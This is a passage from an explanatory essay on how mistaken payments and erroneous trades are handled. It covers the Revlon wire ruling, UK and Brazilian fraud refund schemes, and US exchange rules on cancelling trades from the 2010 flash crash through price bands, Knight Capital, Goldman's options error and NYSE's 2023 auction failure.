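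The main objection to the 2022 ruling is that it weakens finality. The lenders argued that under *Banque Worms* a recipient should not have to wonder whether she may keep a wire. The judges replied that the recipient in that 1991 case had no reason for suspicion, and that the lenders' reading would protect even people who knew about a mistake. Their reply seems logically right to me, but it means that recipients of surprising payments have to judge whether they may keep the money. The hardship in this case was small, because returning the money would leave the lenders "exactly where they contracted to be," according to the opinion, as quoted by the law firm Kelley Drye.

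According to another law firm, Vinson & Elkins, the loan market responded to Furman's decision by adding "Revlon blocker" clauses to its standard contracts, to avoid the same outcome after future mistaken payments. Banks began doing this before the appeal was decided. The clauses settle in advance whether a recipient can keep a mistaken payment, a question Citibank spent two years litigating.

### Refunds for people deceived into paying

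Citibank knew who had its money, and a court promptly barred the managers from disposing of it. Someone who sends £2,000 to a fraudster usually has neither advantage. Instant payment systems, such as Faster Payments in the UK and Pix in Brazil, move money between ordinary bank accounts within seconds. The payer can't recall it on her own, and the fraudster can move it on just as quickly. These payments are therefore almost as final as large bank transfers, but consumers don't have a bank's lawyers to help them recover the money.

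British regulators call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the victim authorises the payment and pushes it to the fraudster. Since 7 October 2024 the UK has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims. The rule covers transfers between UK accounts but excludes victims who were grossly negligent, as Credit Connect reports in *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025). It protects small businesses and charities as well as individuals. It applies only to deception, so it does not cover a payer who types the wrong account number or a customer in an ordinary dispute with a builder.

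Firms must repay up to £85,000, although they can choose to pay more. They can deduct an excess of up to £100, but not from vulnerable customers, according to FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed*. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which runs the scheme, splits the cost equally between the firm that sent the money and the firm that received it. If a victim loses £10,000 and her bank deducts £100, she gets back £9,900 and each firm pays £4,950. Making the receiving firm pay is sensible because it gave the fraudster an account and is well placed to notice money moving quickly in and out of it.

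The refund is a new payment that leaves the original transfer in place, so it is compensation in the sense used earlier. If the fraudster has spent the £10,000 on a used car, the seller keeps the money and need not worry about how the buyer got it. The victim can therefore recover almost everything even though the original payment is final. If the fraudster keeps the proceeds, the two firms bear the loss and presumably pass some of it on to their customers.

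Brazil's central bank took a different approach with Pix. Its Special Return Mechanism, introduced in 2021, lets a victim's bank ask the recipient's bank to freeze the suspected proceeds of fraud and return them. The mechanism also covers technical failures by the banks, but not payments sent to the wrong recipient because of the payer's own mistake. How much a victim recovers depends on how much money is left. If she loses 1,000 reais and the fraudster has already withdrawn 900 from the only account that received the money, the mechanism can return at most 100. The central bank has since extended it to follow money into further accounts, which should help if the fraudster has transferred the money but not if he has withdrawn it as cash.

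The Brazilian method takes the money back from the fraudster, so it costs honest people less when it works. The British method is far more reliable for the victim, and it gives banks a stronger reason to prevent fraud because they pay even when the money can't be recovered.

### What the British scheme has repaid

In the 18 months to 31 March 2026, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases that the scheme covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's data page (2026). The other 12% includes losses above the cap and amounts that firms deducted as an excess. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35.

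Many losses fall outside the scheme. The consultancy Frontier Economics found in *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) that victims recovered 65% of all confirmed APP losses, up from 54% before the scheme.

Frontier also estimated that APP losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. It compared October 2024 to June 2025 with April to December 2023, counting only scams that victims reported within six months. The banks' trade association, UK Finance, found that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025 from the previous year. The two figures cover different periods, and UK Finance counts cases when firms close them rather than when the scam took place. UK Finance also points out that Frontier's method misses many romance and investment scams, which it says are increasing and which victims can take a long time to report.

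Frontier had no comparison group of similar banks exempt from the rule. Its best evidence that the rule reduced fraud is that losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand, which had the most to gain from better controls. This is suggestive, but firms with unusually bad figures one year often do better the next even when nothing has changed.

Some fraud may also have moved elsewhere. Frontier found that losses from international APP scams, which the scheme does not cover, had risen by £39 million a year since 2023. The Payment Systems Regulator cites a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, which is the £73 million minus the £44 million to £56 million a year that Frontier estimates firms spent on prevention, claims handling and compliance. If the scheme had caused the whole rise in international scams, that benefit would become a loss of £10 million to £22 million.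 That assumption is pessimistic, and these sums leave out the distress that victims avoid when fewer scams succeed.

Critics had predicted that guaranteed refunds would make people careless. The regulator sees no sign of this and notes that firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. But the rejection rate is a poor measure of carelessness, because it depends on how strictly firms judge their customers. Frontier found that one firm rejected over a quarter of its cases on this ground, while others rejected none. The number of scams also rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of lower-value frauds such as fake sales. Shoppers may have become less careful, or criminals may have switched to smaller amounts that attract less scrutiny. The evidence rules out a collapse in caution, but people may have become somewhat less careful.

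Firms also differ in how often they deduct the excess. Those that had joined an earlier voluntary refund code deducted the excess in 53% of cases, compared with 93% for firms that had not joined. Someone who loses £80 to a fake seller may therefore get everything back from one bank and nothing from another. The regulator plans to consult on more consistent rules before the end of 2026.

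## Cancelling erroneous trades up to the flash crash of 2010

A mistaken bank transfer mainly affects the sender and recipient, but a mistaken trade on an exchange also produces a false public price, which can harm people outside the trade. Other traders may act on that price, mutual funds may use it to value their shares, and brokers may use it to decide whether a customer who borrowed to invest must put up more money. Exchanges therefore have a reason to cancel some trades even if the two sides could settle the mistake between themselves.

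According to IOSCO, an exchange wants to correct false price information but also wants traders to be able to count on their trades, and these aims sometimes conflict. IOSCO leaves each exchange to weigh them and accepts that some will let nearly every trade stand.

The incidents it collected from 2001 to 2003 had very different causes. In London, a dealer entered orders for nearly £300 million of shares when he apparently meant £3 million, and the FTSE 100 index fell by almost 2.5% during the closing auction. On Nasdaq, one customer's orders got caught in a software loop, and the exchange cancelled every trade made in Corinthian Colleges shares during a 12-minute period. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange voided about 600 futures trades after a falling price set off a chain of stop orders, instructions to trade automatically once the price reaches a chosen level. Each stop order worked as its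 owner had instructed, and nobody had mistyped anything, but together the orders produced a price that made no sense.

In *ERCC Recommendations Error trade cancellation*, ICMA, a trade association for the debt markets, recommends allowing cancellation only for incorrect execution, such as typing too many zeroes, and not for a poor trading decision. American stock exchanges relied mainly on the price to decide whether to cancel a trade.

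An exchange that announces it might cancel a large trade may set off another round of automatic orders, but if it stays silent, people keep trading on a price that it might erase. IOSCO found that exchanges handled this in various ways and did not recommend any particular approach.

### How the rules worked before the crash

In May 2010 the American exchanges compared a suspect trade with a reference price, usually the consolidated last sale (the most recent trade reported on any market). The SEC (2010) summarized the test in the order that later changed it. During normal hours, an exchange could cancel a trade only if its price was at least 10% away from the reference price for a stock at $25 or less, 5% for a stock above $25 and up to $50, or 3% for a stock above $50. If the last sale was at $40, the exchange could cancel a trade at $38 or below, or at $42 or above, but not one at $38.50,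 even if the seller had plainly mistyped the price.

The thresholds doubled before the market opened and after it closed, when fewer people trade and prices move more. If an event affected five or more securities, the threshold was 10% for all of them at any time of day.

Fixed steps like these produce odd results near the price boundaries. A trade at $23 is about 8% below a last sale of $25.01, so an exchange could cancel it. If the last sale had been at $25.00, the threshold would have been 10% and the trade would have stood.

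The exchanges generally had to act within 30 minutes of detecting an erroneous trade, unless the circumstances were extraordinary. They could also consider factors such as news about the company, a recent trading halt, overall market conditions, and whether the stock was newly listed.

An exchange could choose a higher threshold than the standard one for cancelling a trade. Traders could therefore use the published percentages to tell which trades were fairly safe, but not which ones the exchange would cancel. Someone who bought a $40 stock at $39 could expect to keep it, but someone who bought it at $30 couldn't know until the exchange decided.

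### The prices of 6 May 2010

Stocks were already falling on 6 May because of worries about European debt. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. they fell more than 5% further in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, found that about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price. The other 14% fell further, and some traded at a penny.

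The most absurd prices came from stub quotes. Market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell a stock, had to post both a buying price and a selling price. A firm that did not want to trade could meet this requirement with stub quotes, offering to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000. When other buyers withdrew, stub quotes were sometimes the only offers to buy, so orders to sell at the best available price were filled at those prices.

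Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on an exchange like those of a company, were affected most. A large fund that tracked American growth stocks traded for less than a cent at 2:47 p.m. Another, holding the whole American stock market, traded at 15 cents at 2:55 p.m., when the market had already recovered much of its loss. Shares in both funds normally cost tens of dollars.

The staffs of the CFTC and SEC found no evidence that a mistyped order had set off the crash, though they did not rule it out. They suspected that stop-loss orders had made it worse. An investor with a stop-loss order at $36 had asked to sell at whatever price was available once the stock fell to $36, and that price might be a penny. ICMA's test of incorrect execution would probably have left most of these trades in place. Under a price test, the trades at a penny clearly qualified for cancellation, but someone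 still had to decide how far above a penny the cancellations should go.

### Why the line was at 60%

Because so many securities were affected, the standard threshold for cancelling trades was 10%. The exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, used their discretion to raise it to 60%. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*, which takes the count from the regulators' joint report. About 70% of these securities were exchange-traded funds.

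BATS, one of the exchanges, later told the SEC that traders had to wait for the decision because the exchanges needed time to agree on a percentage. It said that choosing the moment from which to take the reference price had "nothing to do" with the delay. The written rules had left the percentage open, so a dozen exchanges had to settle it after the event, when it was already possible to identify who would gain or lose from each figure.

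In slides for a joint meeting with the CFTC that month, the SEC (2010) sorted trades by how far the price had fallen. The totals, about 2 billion shares worth $56 billion, match those in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* for the 20 minutes from 2:40 p.m.

| Fall in price | Trades | Value of trades | Effect of a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 4,912,125 | $37.4 billion | Stand |
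| 10% to 30% | 76,813 | $608 million | Stand |
| 30% to 60% | 10,313 | $48 million | Stand |
| 60% to 90% | 2,963 | $7.7 million | Cancelled |
| 90% to 100% | 11,510 | $0.6 million | Cancelled |

The table accounts for about 14,500 of the cancelled trades. The rest presumably include trades at absurdly high prices.

Most of the trades beyond the 60% threshold were far beyond it. In the bottom row, sellers sold about 3.6 million shares at an average of 16 cents each. At an illustrative value of $40 a share, they would have received less than $600,000 for $142 million of stock. Any threshold between 50% and 90% would have cancelled these trades. Lowering the threshold from 60% to 50% would have added only 1,682 cancellations, and raising it to 70% would have removed 1,056, so the exact threshold mattered less than the complaints about it might suggest.

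The gap between 60% and the standard 10% mattered much more. About 87,000 trades fell between the two, six times as many as the table shows beyond the 60% line. Judging by the value of the trades in each band, the sellers received between $107 million and $210 million less than they would have at the earlier prices. Part of that loss reflected the general fall in the market, which no exchange would have reversed, but some was plainly due to the disruption. Procter & Gamble's shares, for example, fell from more than $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes and were back above $60 about a minute later. The low was 36% below the 2:40 price, so none of those trades was cancelled. Someone who sold 100 shares at the low received about $2,200 less than they would have at the 2:40 price.

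Suppose a stock traded at $40 before the plunge. A fall of 60% takes it to $16, so a trade at $17 stands and the exchange cancels one at $15. Two investors' stop-loss orders, each for 1,000 shares, go through seconds apart, the first at $17 and the second at $15. The first investor receives $17,000 for shares that are soon worth $40,000 again, a loss of $23,000. The second sold at a worse price, but she gets her shares back and loses nothing.

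The effect on buyers is the opposite. Suppose a trader bought the 1,000 shares at $15 and resold them a few minutes later at $38, for an apparent profit of $23,000. The exchange cancels her purchase but not her sale, because $38 is only 5% below the reference price. She is now short, meaning she has sold shares she does not have, and she must buy them to deliver to her customer. If she pays $40 each, she loses $2,000, which leaves her $25,000 worse off than she thought she was. If she had originally paid $17 instead of $15, she would have kept a profit of $21,000.

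It is hard to feel sorry for a firm that bought shares for a penny through a placeholder bid it never expected anyone to accept. The trader who bid $15 has a better case, since she was buying when almost nobody else would, but a rule based only on price treats both the same way.

### The September 2010 rules

The exchanges proposed new rules in June 2010, and the SEC approved them on 10 September as a trial lasting until 10 December. The main change was to fix the thresholds for large events in advance. Which threshold applied depended on how many securities had possible errors within five minutes or less. FINRA proposed the same 30% threshold for the largest events so that its decisions would match those of the exchanges (Federal Register, 2010).

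In June the SEC had approved temporary trading pauses for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. A few trades could still go through before every market had stopped, and the new rules also covered these "leakage" trades.

| Situation | Threshold | Usual reference price | For a $40 stock, cancel at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to four securities | 10%, 5% or 3%, depending on the stock's price | Last sale | $38 |
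| Five to 19 securities | 10% | Last sale before the trade | $36 |
| 20 or more securities | 30% | A price from before the event, which the exchanges could choose together | $28 |
| Trades around a pause | 10%, 5% or 3%, depending on the stock's price | The price that triggered the pause | $34.20, if the pause began at $36 |

For funds that use borrowing or derivatives to magnify an index's movements, the rules multiplied the threshold for trades around a pause. A fund that doubled the daily return of its index and cost $60 a share had a threshold of 6% instead of 3%.

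In large events, the exchanges would now review trades on their own initiative and cancel everything beyond the threshold. Sellers would not need to know they had a right to complain, and an exchange could not raise the threshold because the number of cancellations looked alarming. The exchanges could still weigh other factors, but only in events with fewer than five securities and no trading pause.

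Based on the bands in the SEC's slides, a 30% threshold would have led to about 10,300 more cancelled trades on 6 May. The investors who sold at $15 and $17 would have got their shares back, but an investor who sold at $29 would not.

The threshold is probably higher for larger events, even though more people need help, because a fall across many stocks is more likely to reflect what traders really think, and because cancelling the trades disrupts more positions. But the threshold rises abruptly, so a trade 25% below the reference price would be void if the event involved 19 securities and valid if it involved 20.

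The rules were also clearer about technical faults, letting the exchanges depart from the thresholds if one of their own systems malfunctioned but not if a customer's system did. The exchanges also lost the power to cancel trades outside the usual limits because of "extraordinary market conditions or other circumstances." Under these rules, a fault like the Corinthian Colleges loop would not in itself have been a reason to cancel trades close to the market price.

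This makes sense as a way to encourage care. The firm can test its software and limit how much it trades, but the strangers on the other side can't do either for it, and they usually can't tell that the orders are a mistake. An exchange's own fault is different because its customers had no control over the system that failed. The drawback is that an honest firm may face a ruinous loss from a brief fault that had no noticeable effect on prices.

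### Objections from traders and investors

The SEC received nine comment letters. Five supported the aim of clearer rules but wanted the exchanges to go further. Two complained about the changes without opposing them, and one of these used the phrase "overly complex and opaque".

Four firms, including the asset manager BlackRock and the trading firms GETCO and Knight, were especially worried about hedged traders, who are left exposed to price changes if an exchange cancels one side of the hedge. Suppose that during a crash a trader buys 1,000 shares of an index fund at $15 and simultaneously sells short 1,000 shares of a similar fund at $38. If both funds return to $40, she makes $25,000 on the purchase and loses $2,000 on the short sale. If both settle at $30, she makes $15,000 on the purchase and $8,000 on the short sale. Her profit is $23,000 either way, so she does not need to predict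 the market's direction. If the exchange cancels the $15 purchase, she has only the short sale. She then loses $2,000 if the fund she sold goes to $40 and $12,000 if it goes to $50, and she may not learn of the cancellation until the price has moved.

GETCO pointed out that the uncertainty does the most harm when markets are volatile. Firms that don't know which of their trades will be cancelled may stop trading until they find out, just when the market needs buyers. Others may hedge against positions they only suspect they have, which adds to the volatility.

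The prospect of cancellation can also discourage people from buying. Suppose a stock plunges from $40 and a trader considers bidding $25. If a malfunction caused the plunge, the price recovers and the exchange may cancel her purchase. If real news about the company caused it, the exchange is more likely to let the trade stand, leaving her with shares that may keep falling. She might sensibly wait, but if everyone does, the price falls further.

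A fixed threshold helps because it at least lets a bidder work out which bids are safe. In an event with 20 or more securities, a bid of $29 would be safe if the exchanges used $40 as the reference price. But a fixed threshold does nothing to encourage bids below $28 or to protect a hedged trader whose purchase price is beyond the threshold.

The same four firms proposed that exchanges adjust the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it. If the exchange raised the price of the $15 trade to $40, the trader who resold at $38 would have a fixed loss of $2,000 and no open position. If the exchange cancelled the trade and she learned of it only when the stock was at $44, she would lose $6,000. Adjustment therefore protects her from an unexpected position, but not from losing her profit.

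Unlike cancellation, adjusting the price can force a buyer to pay more than they offered. Someone who bid $15 for 1,000 shares because he had $15,000 to spend would owe $40,000. A market maker whose placeholder bid bought 100,000 shares at a penny would go from owing $1,000 to owing $4 million. An exchange could limit the increase by adjusting the price only as far as the cancellation threshold, here $28, but the seller would then still receive $12 a share less than the earlier price.

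The SEC did not require adjustment. It said the new rules were a "productive first step" that should not wait for larger reforms, and that it would keep working with the markets on better ways to resolve erroneous trades. This was reasonable, given that the alternative was to leave the old discretion in place, but it left the problem of hedged positions for later.

### Reference prices, manipulation and prevention

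BlackRock and another commenter, CSS, doubted that the rules would remove as much discretion as they appeared to. A 30% threshold is measured from a reference price, and in the largest events the exchanges could still choose both that price and the period under review. BATS replied that some flexibility was "critical" because the last sale is sometimes the wrong reference price.

BATS was right about this. Suppose a $40 stock falls in steps of 4%, first to $38.40, then to about $36.86. After 24 steps it trades at about $15. Each trade is less than 5% below the one before it, so a test based on the last sale would let all of them stand. The exchanges have to use a price from before the fall, and they can't know in advance when a fall will begin. Discretion over the starting point is easier to defend than discretion over the percentage, because the data usually show when a sudden plunge began.

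The trading firm Knight made the opposite complaint, that numerical rules were too rigid. It preferred general principles, particularly for rarely traded stocks and for companies with important news. If a drug company's main product fails a trial, for example, a 40% fall in its share price within a minute may be justified. Principles would let an exchange take this into account, but on 6 May the exchanges' discretion had added to the uncertainty.

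The Investment Company Institute, which represents American funds, worried that traders might push an event across a threshold on purpose. Suppose 19 stocks have fallen, and a trader has bought 10,000 shares of one of them at $30, 25% below the reference price of $40. Her purchase would be cancelled under the 10% threshold. If she can cause an erroneous trade in a 20th stock, the threshold rises to 30%, her purchase stands, and she makes $100,000 when the price recovers to $40.

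The SEC answered that it would "vigorously pursue" illegal manipulation and would watch during the trial for thresholds that encouraged it. The scheme would be difficult to carry out, because the trader would have to know within minutes how many stocks the exchanges would count. Still, punishing manipulators afterwards only partly deals with the incentive, and a gentler slope between the two thresholds would have reduced the incentive without regulators having to catch anyone.

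SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, noticed that the trading pauses would let worse trades stand. Under the ordinary rule, an exchange could cancel a trade at $38 in a stock priced at $40. If the stock fell to $36 and triggered a pause, the exchange would measure trades against $36, and only those at $34.20 or below would be cancelled. SIFMA suggested cancelling any trade more than 2% or five cents from the trigger price, whichever was greater, which would have set the cutoff at $35.28.

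The SEC replied that a pause should prevent most such trades, and that breaking a trade is an extreme step. It said exchanges should do so only when the price is far enough from the market that the parties "should have been on notice" of a possible error. The Second Circuit later reasoned similarly that Revlon's lenders should have asked whether Citibank meant to pay them. But the court examined the evidence for two years, while an exchange infers notice from the percentage by which the price differs from the market, and generally has to act within half an hour.

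Several commenters thought it would be better to prevent erroneous trades than to cancel them. The asset manager Wellington wanted exchanges to cancel trades only in extraordinary circumstances and to concentrate on prevention. Others suggested that exchanges reject any order far from the current price. IOSCO had found in 2005 that nearly all the exchanges it surveyed already took some measures to prevent errors, such as limits on the price or size of an order.

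After voiding those 600 trades in July 2003, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced a mechanism that briefly halts trading when a chain of stop orders would push the price too far. At 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the mechanism paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. The price then rebounded, according to the CFTC and SEC. The pause may not have caused the rebound, and stocks kept trading at absurd prices for at least another ten minutes. But the pause left nobody with only one side of a hedge, and it did not require a dozen exchanges to agree afterwards on how large a price move justified cancelling a trade.

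GETCO wanted something similar for stocks, a "limit up/down" system that would prevent trades outside a moving price range. It predicted that this would "virtually eliminate clearly erroneous trades." The SEC promised to keep working on such measures, and price bands of this kind later prevented many trades like those cancelled in 2010.

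## Price limits in place of most trade cancellations, 2010 to 2026

In 2013 American stock markets introduced Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), the kind of system that GETCO had asked for after the flash crash. LULD sets a price band for each stock, which is the range within which it may trade at a given moment.

### How the bands work

The limits are a fixed percentage above and below the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The first limits of the day generally depend on the opening trade at the exchange where the stock is listed, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026). For stocks above $3, Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* lists limits of 5% either side for the larger, more heavily traded ones and 10% for the rest, with wider limits for cheaper stocks.

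If a heavily traded stock has averaged $25, its limits are $23.75 and $26.25. When the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, the stock enters what the LULD Plan calls a limit state, and traders have 15 seconds to fill or withdraw the orders at that price. If they don't, the listing exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five. A bid below the lower limit, such as a stub quote at a penny, can still appear on screens, but nobody can sell to it.

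The five-minute average also deals with the $40 stock that fell to $15 in steps of 4%. If the stock had been trading at $40 for several minutes, its lower limit would be about $38. The first step, to $38.40, would go through, but the second, to $36.86, would not. A slower decline would still be possible because the band moves down with the average.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The bands were not yet in force on 1 August 2012, when a software fault hit Knight Capital, the trading firm that had called the 2010 rules too rigid. At the time, Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American stocks.

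The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a technician who installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and on the eighth server the switch still turned that function on. The old function no longer kept count of the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, had sold short another $3.15 billion, and lost over $460 million.

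The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) examined about 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six smaller ones (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*). It cancelled trades at least 30% above or below the day's opening price, according to its notice, quoted by NPR. The 2010 rules set the same threshold for events involving 20 or more securities. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14. The cutoff for its shares was $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange*, so a purchase at $14 was cancelled but one at $4.60 stood.

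Knight got less relief because its fault had affected so many stocks. Harley-Davidson shares, for example, fell from $43.23 to $37.84. Measured from the higher price, the 5% threshold for a small event would have covered trades at about $41.07 or below. The 30% threshold for a large event covered only trades at about $30.26 or below, and the price never fell that far. The argument for a higher threshold in large events is that such moves usually reflect traders' real opinions. That was not true here, although the people trading with Knight could hardly have known it.

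Knight wanted to cancel more trades, but the SEC held to the rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, later said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes," quoted in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Knight's shareholders lost about 70% of their equity, and a group of other firms rescued the company. Knight's orders also moved prices by more than 10% in 37 stocks where it made over half the trades, so some outsiders lost money and others got better prices than they would have otherwise.

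This strictness was risky, because Knight's failure could have disrupted many brokers that sent it orders if nobody had rescued it. But cancelling the trades would have moved the loss to people who had bought and sold at ordinary-looking prices, and Knight was much better placed to prevent the loss. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

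### Goldman Sachs and the repriced options

A year later Goldman Sachs made a similar mistake and recovered most of its money. On 20 August 2013 it sent many faulty orders to the options exchanges. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. Goldman had meant the orders to wait inside its own system for matching customer orders, but a configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1, according to the SEC. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the market opening.

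Cancellations and price adjustments cut Goldman's potential loss from $500 million to about $38 million, JD Supra reports. The options exchanges had their own rules on clearly erroneous trades, and officials spent hours reviewing thousands of transactions. Goldman's losses were reduced at the expense of many trading firms on the other side, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Themis Trading. NYSE's two options markets cancelled roughly 80% of the erroneous contracts, according to an unnamed Reuters source cited in Fox Business' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions*.

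Goldman avoided about 92% of its potential loss, while Knight bore nearly all of its own, although Goldman had not been obviously more careful. Goldman's orders were all priced at $1, whatever the option was worth, so many were far from the market price. Most of Knight's trades were fairly close to it. A price test therefore gives more relief for a cruder mistake. The SEC's 2010 reasoning about notice supports this result, since a $10 option offered for $1 looks like a mistake and most of Knight's prices did not.

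The exchanges adjusted the price of some of Goldman's trades instead of cancelling them. Four firms had proposed price adjustments for stocks in 2010. Adjustments are especially useful for options because dealers usually hedge options by trading the underlying shares, and an options exchange that cancels the options trades cannot cancel the share trades.

Suppose a dealer buys options on 1,000 shares at $1 a share when similar options cost $4. She expects the options to gain about 60 cents a share for every dollar the stock rises, so she sells 600 shares short to protect herself. The stock then rises by $2. If the exchange cancels the options, she has lost $1,200 on the short sale with nothing to offset it. If it reprices them at $4, she has to pay another $3,000, but the options' gain of about $1,200 covers her loss on the shares.

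As with shares, repricing can leave an individual owing more than she can afford. An exchange could reprice trades between professionals and cancel those that involve ordinary customers, but a dealer who had hedged a trade with a customer would again be left with only the hedge.

### The case for deciding in advance

A month after Goldman's error, the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of American finance specialists, most of them academics, objected to the way exchanges cancelled trades. Its paper *Breaking Bad Trades* (2013) criticized one options exchange for using its discretion to reverse Goldman's trades. The committee shared the worries traders had raised in 2010 about broken hedges and uncertainty. It recommended price bands set in advance, on all trading platforms and for as many financial instruments as possible.

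The committee exaggerated when it said the authorities had eventually cancelled most of the 2010 trades at prices far from the preceding ones. Most trades more than 10% away from those prices stood. The committee's argument does not depend on this claim, however, and it openly acknowledged the drawbacks of bands. A narrow band stops more errors but also slows the market's response to real news, and it can block one half of a two-part trade.

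The committee's answer was to let traders waive the bands and accept the consequences. This would suit someone who had thought about an unusual price and still wanted to trade. It would give little protection against faulty software, which could waive the bands by mistake, just as Goldman's configuration error had turned orders that were supposed to wait into live ones.

Bands also don't prevent unwanted trades at normal prices. Even with a 5% band around every stock, Knight could have bought billions of dollars of shares without breaching a limit. After the Knight episode, the industry proposed "kill switches" that would let an exchange cut off a malfunctioning firm, limiting the number of bad trades as well as their prices.

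### Trades inside the band now stand

For nine years American stock exchanges used both price bands and broad powers to cancel trades, but the two had different price limits. If a heavily traded stock had been steady at $60, the 5% band allowed trades down to $57, while the usual 3% cancellation threshold covered any trade at $58.20 or below. A trade at $57.50 was therefore allowed by the band but counted as clearly erroneous under the cancellation rule.

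This mismatch may help explain a surprising result in one of the SEC's *White Papers*, where the data suggested no reduction in clearly erroneous trades after the bands took effect. If exchanges could cancel trades that the bands allowed, the number of erroneous trades would not necessarily fall, even if the bands stopped the most absurd ones.

Traders had asked for a simpler rule before the bands began, and an SEC advisory subcommittee repeated the request in 2016. The exchanges agreed in 2022, and one of them, NYSE Arca, explained the change in a filing published in the Federal Register (2022). Since 1 October 2022, a trade inside the band during regular hours stands unless an exception applies. All the American stock exchanges adopted the rule together, according to MIAX's *New Clearly Erroneous Execution Rule 2621 Effective October 1, 2022* (2022). The same change made the 2010 rules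 permanent after 12 years as a trial originally planned for three months.

NYSE Arca's reasoning was similar to the committee's. It said that bands could offer "superior protection" because they prevent bad trades. The exchanges had also narrowed the bands around the opening and close in 2019, which made them more useful when prices are most erratic. NYSE Arca still wanted to be able to cancel trades if the bands were missing or wrong.

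An exchange can still review trades in securities that the bands do not cover, such as warrants, and trades made when no band was available. It can cancel trades outside the band that its own faulty systems let through, and trades made after the listing exchange has halted the stock. It can also replace the reference price if a band was calculated correctly from a bad starting point.

NYSE Arca illustrates the last exception with a reverse split in which a company combines every ten shares into one. The shares closed at $5 the day before, so each new share should be worth $50, but the stock opens at $5. The system correctly calculates a band of $4.50 to $5.50 from that opening price, so every trade inside the band is at about a tenth of the proper price.

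Suppose a woman who owned 1,000 of the old shares now has 100 new ones, worth $5,000. She sells them at $5 each, for $500. The exchange can use $50 as the reference price instead, which moves the lower limit to $45. It can then cancel her sale, so she gets back shares worth $5,000 and the buyer loses a $4,500 gain.

A band can also be wrong after a trading pause. In another of NYSE Arca's examples, a $20 stock rises to its $22 limit and pauses. If the pause ends without an auction, the system uses the midpoint of the best bid and offer as the new reference price. The only quotes left are a bid at $10 and an offer at $90, so the midpoint is $50 and the new band runs from $45 to $55. The exchange can instead use $22 as the reference price and cancel purchases at $24.20 or above.

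In each case an exchange officer has to decide that the reference price "clearly deviated" from the security's theoretical value. For a reverse split, the officer can check this with one multiplication. The decision is harder for a newly listed company, because its shares may trade well above or below the offering price for good reasons.

### The morning NYSE skipped its auctions

On 24 January 2023, less than four months after the new rule took effect, NYSE opened 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities without the usual auction. After maintenance the night before, staff had sent the shutdown commands to the primary system, which was already off, and left the backup running. Data from the backup later made the primary system treat the auctions as finished. The exchange told its members at 9:48 a.m. that everything was normal, and found out about the missed auctions at about 10:09.

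Without an auction, the first trades executed against whatever orders were left, with no band to limit their prices. More trades went through while the exchange waited for a central data system to send back the bands. According to NYSE's statement, published by Markets Media as *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023), the exchange cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 securities that were made before the bands arrived, at prices further from the reference price than the band percentages allowed.

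The exchange's two conditions did not cover some people who had traded at bad prices. In 84 securities, the first trades were so far from the market that the price bands were set around the wrong prices. Suppose a stock should have opened at $50 but first traded at $40, which produced a band from $38 to $42. The exchange would cancel a sale at $40 made before the band was in place, but not a sale at $41 made a second later, when it was. The exception for a wrong reference price covers corporate actions, new issues and pauses that end without an auction, but not a failed opening.

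Gary DeWaal, a lawyer quoted by Katten (2023), pointed out that the cancellations could also leave traders stuck with follow-on positions. Another exchange, MIAX Pearl, reviewed its own trades from the same period and let them all stand, according to Mondo Visione's *MIAX Pearl Equities Clearly Erroneous Execution Review Of Multiple Trades* (2023).

NYSE also relabelled about 1,369 trades so that they would not count towards the day's high or low. This corrected some of the false price information without changing what anyone owed.

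Firms could claim money from NYSE for losses that cancellation did not repair, and NYSE normally sets aside $500,000 a month for disruptions. In ThinkAdvisor's *Investors Burned in NYSE Trading Chaos Demand Compensation* (2023), law professor James Cox put individual investors' chances of full recovery "somewhere between slim and none." Individuals depended on their brokers because only member firms could claim, and those firms had to give written notice within three business days (NYSE, 2022).

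NYSE promised to pay more than its monthly fund suggested, covering all losses on orders it had received but not on trades elsewhere that its false prices had set off. Three firms estimated that this would cover roughly 60% of claims, according to American Banker's *NYSE plans to pay in full majority of claims tied to glitch* (2023). The exchange eventually paid its members over $5.77 million. In March 2026 it agreed to pay a $9 million penalty to settle the SEC's case, without admitting or denying the findings.

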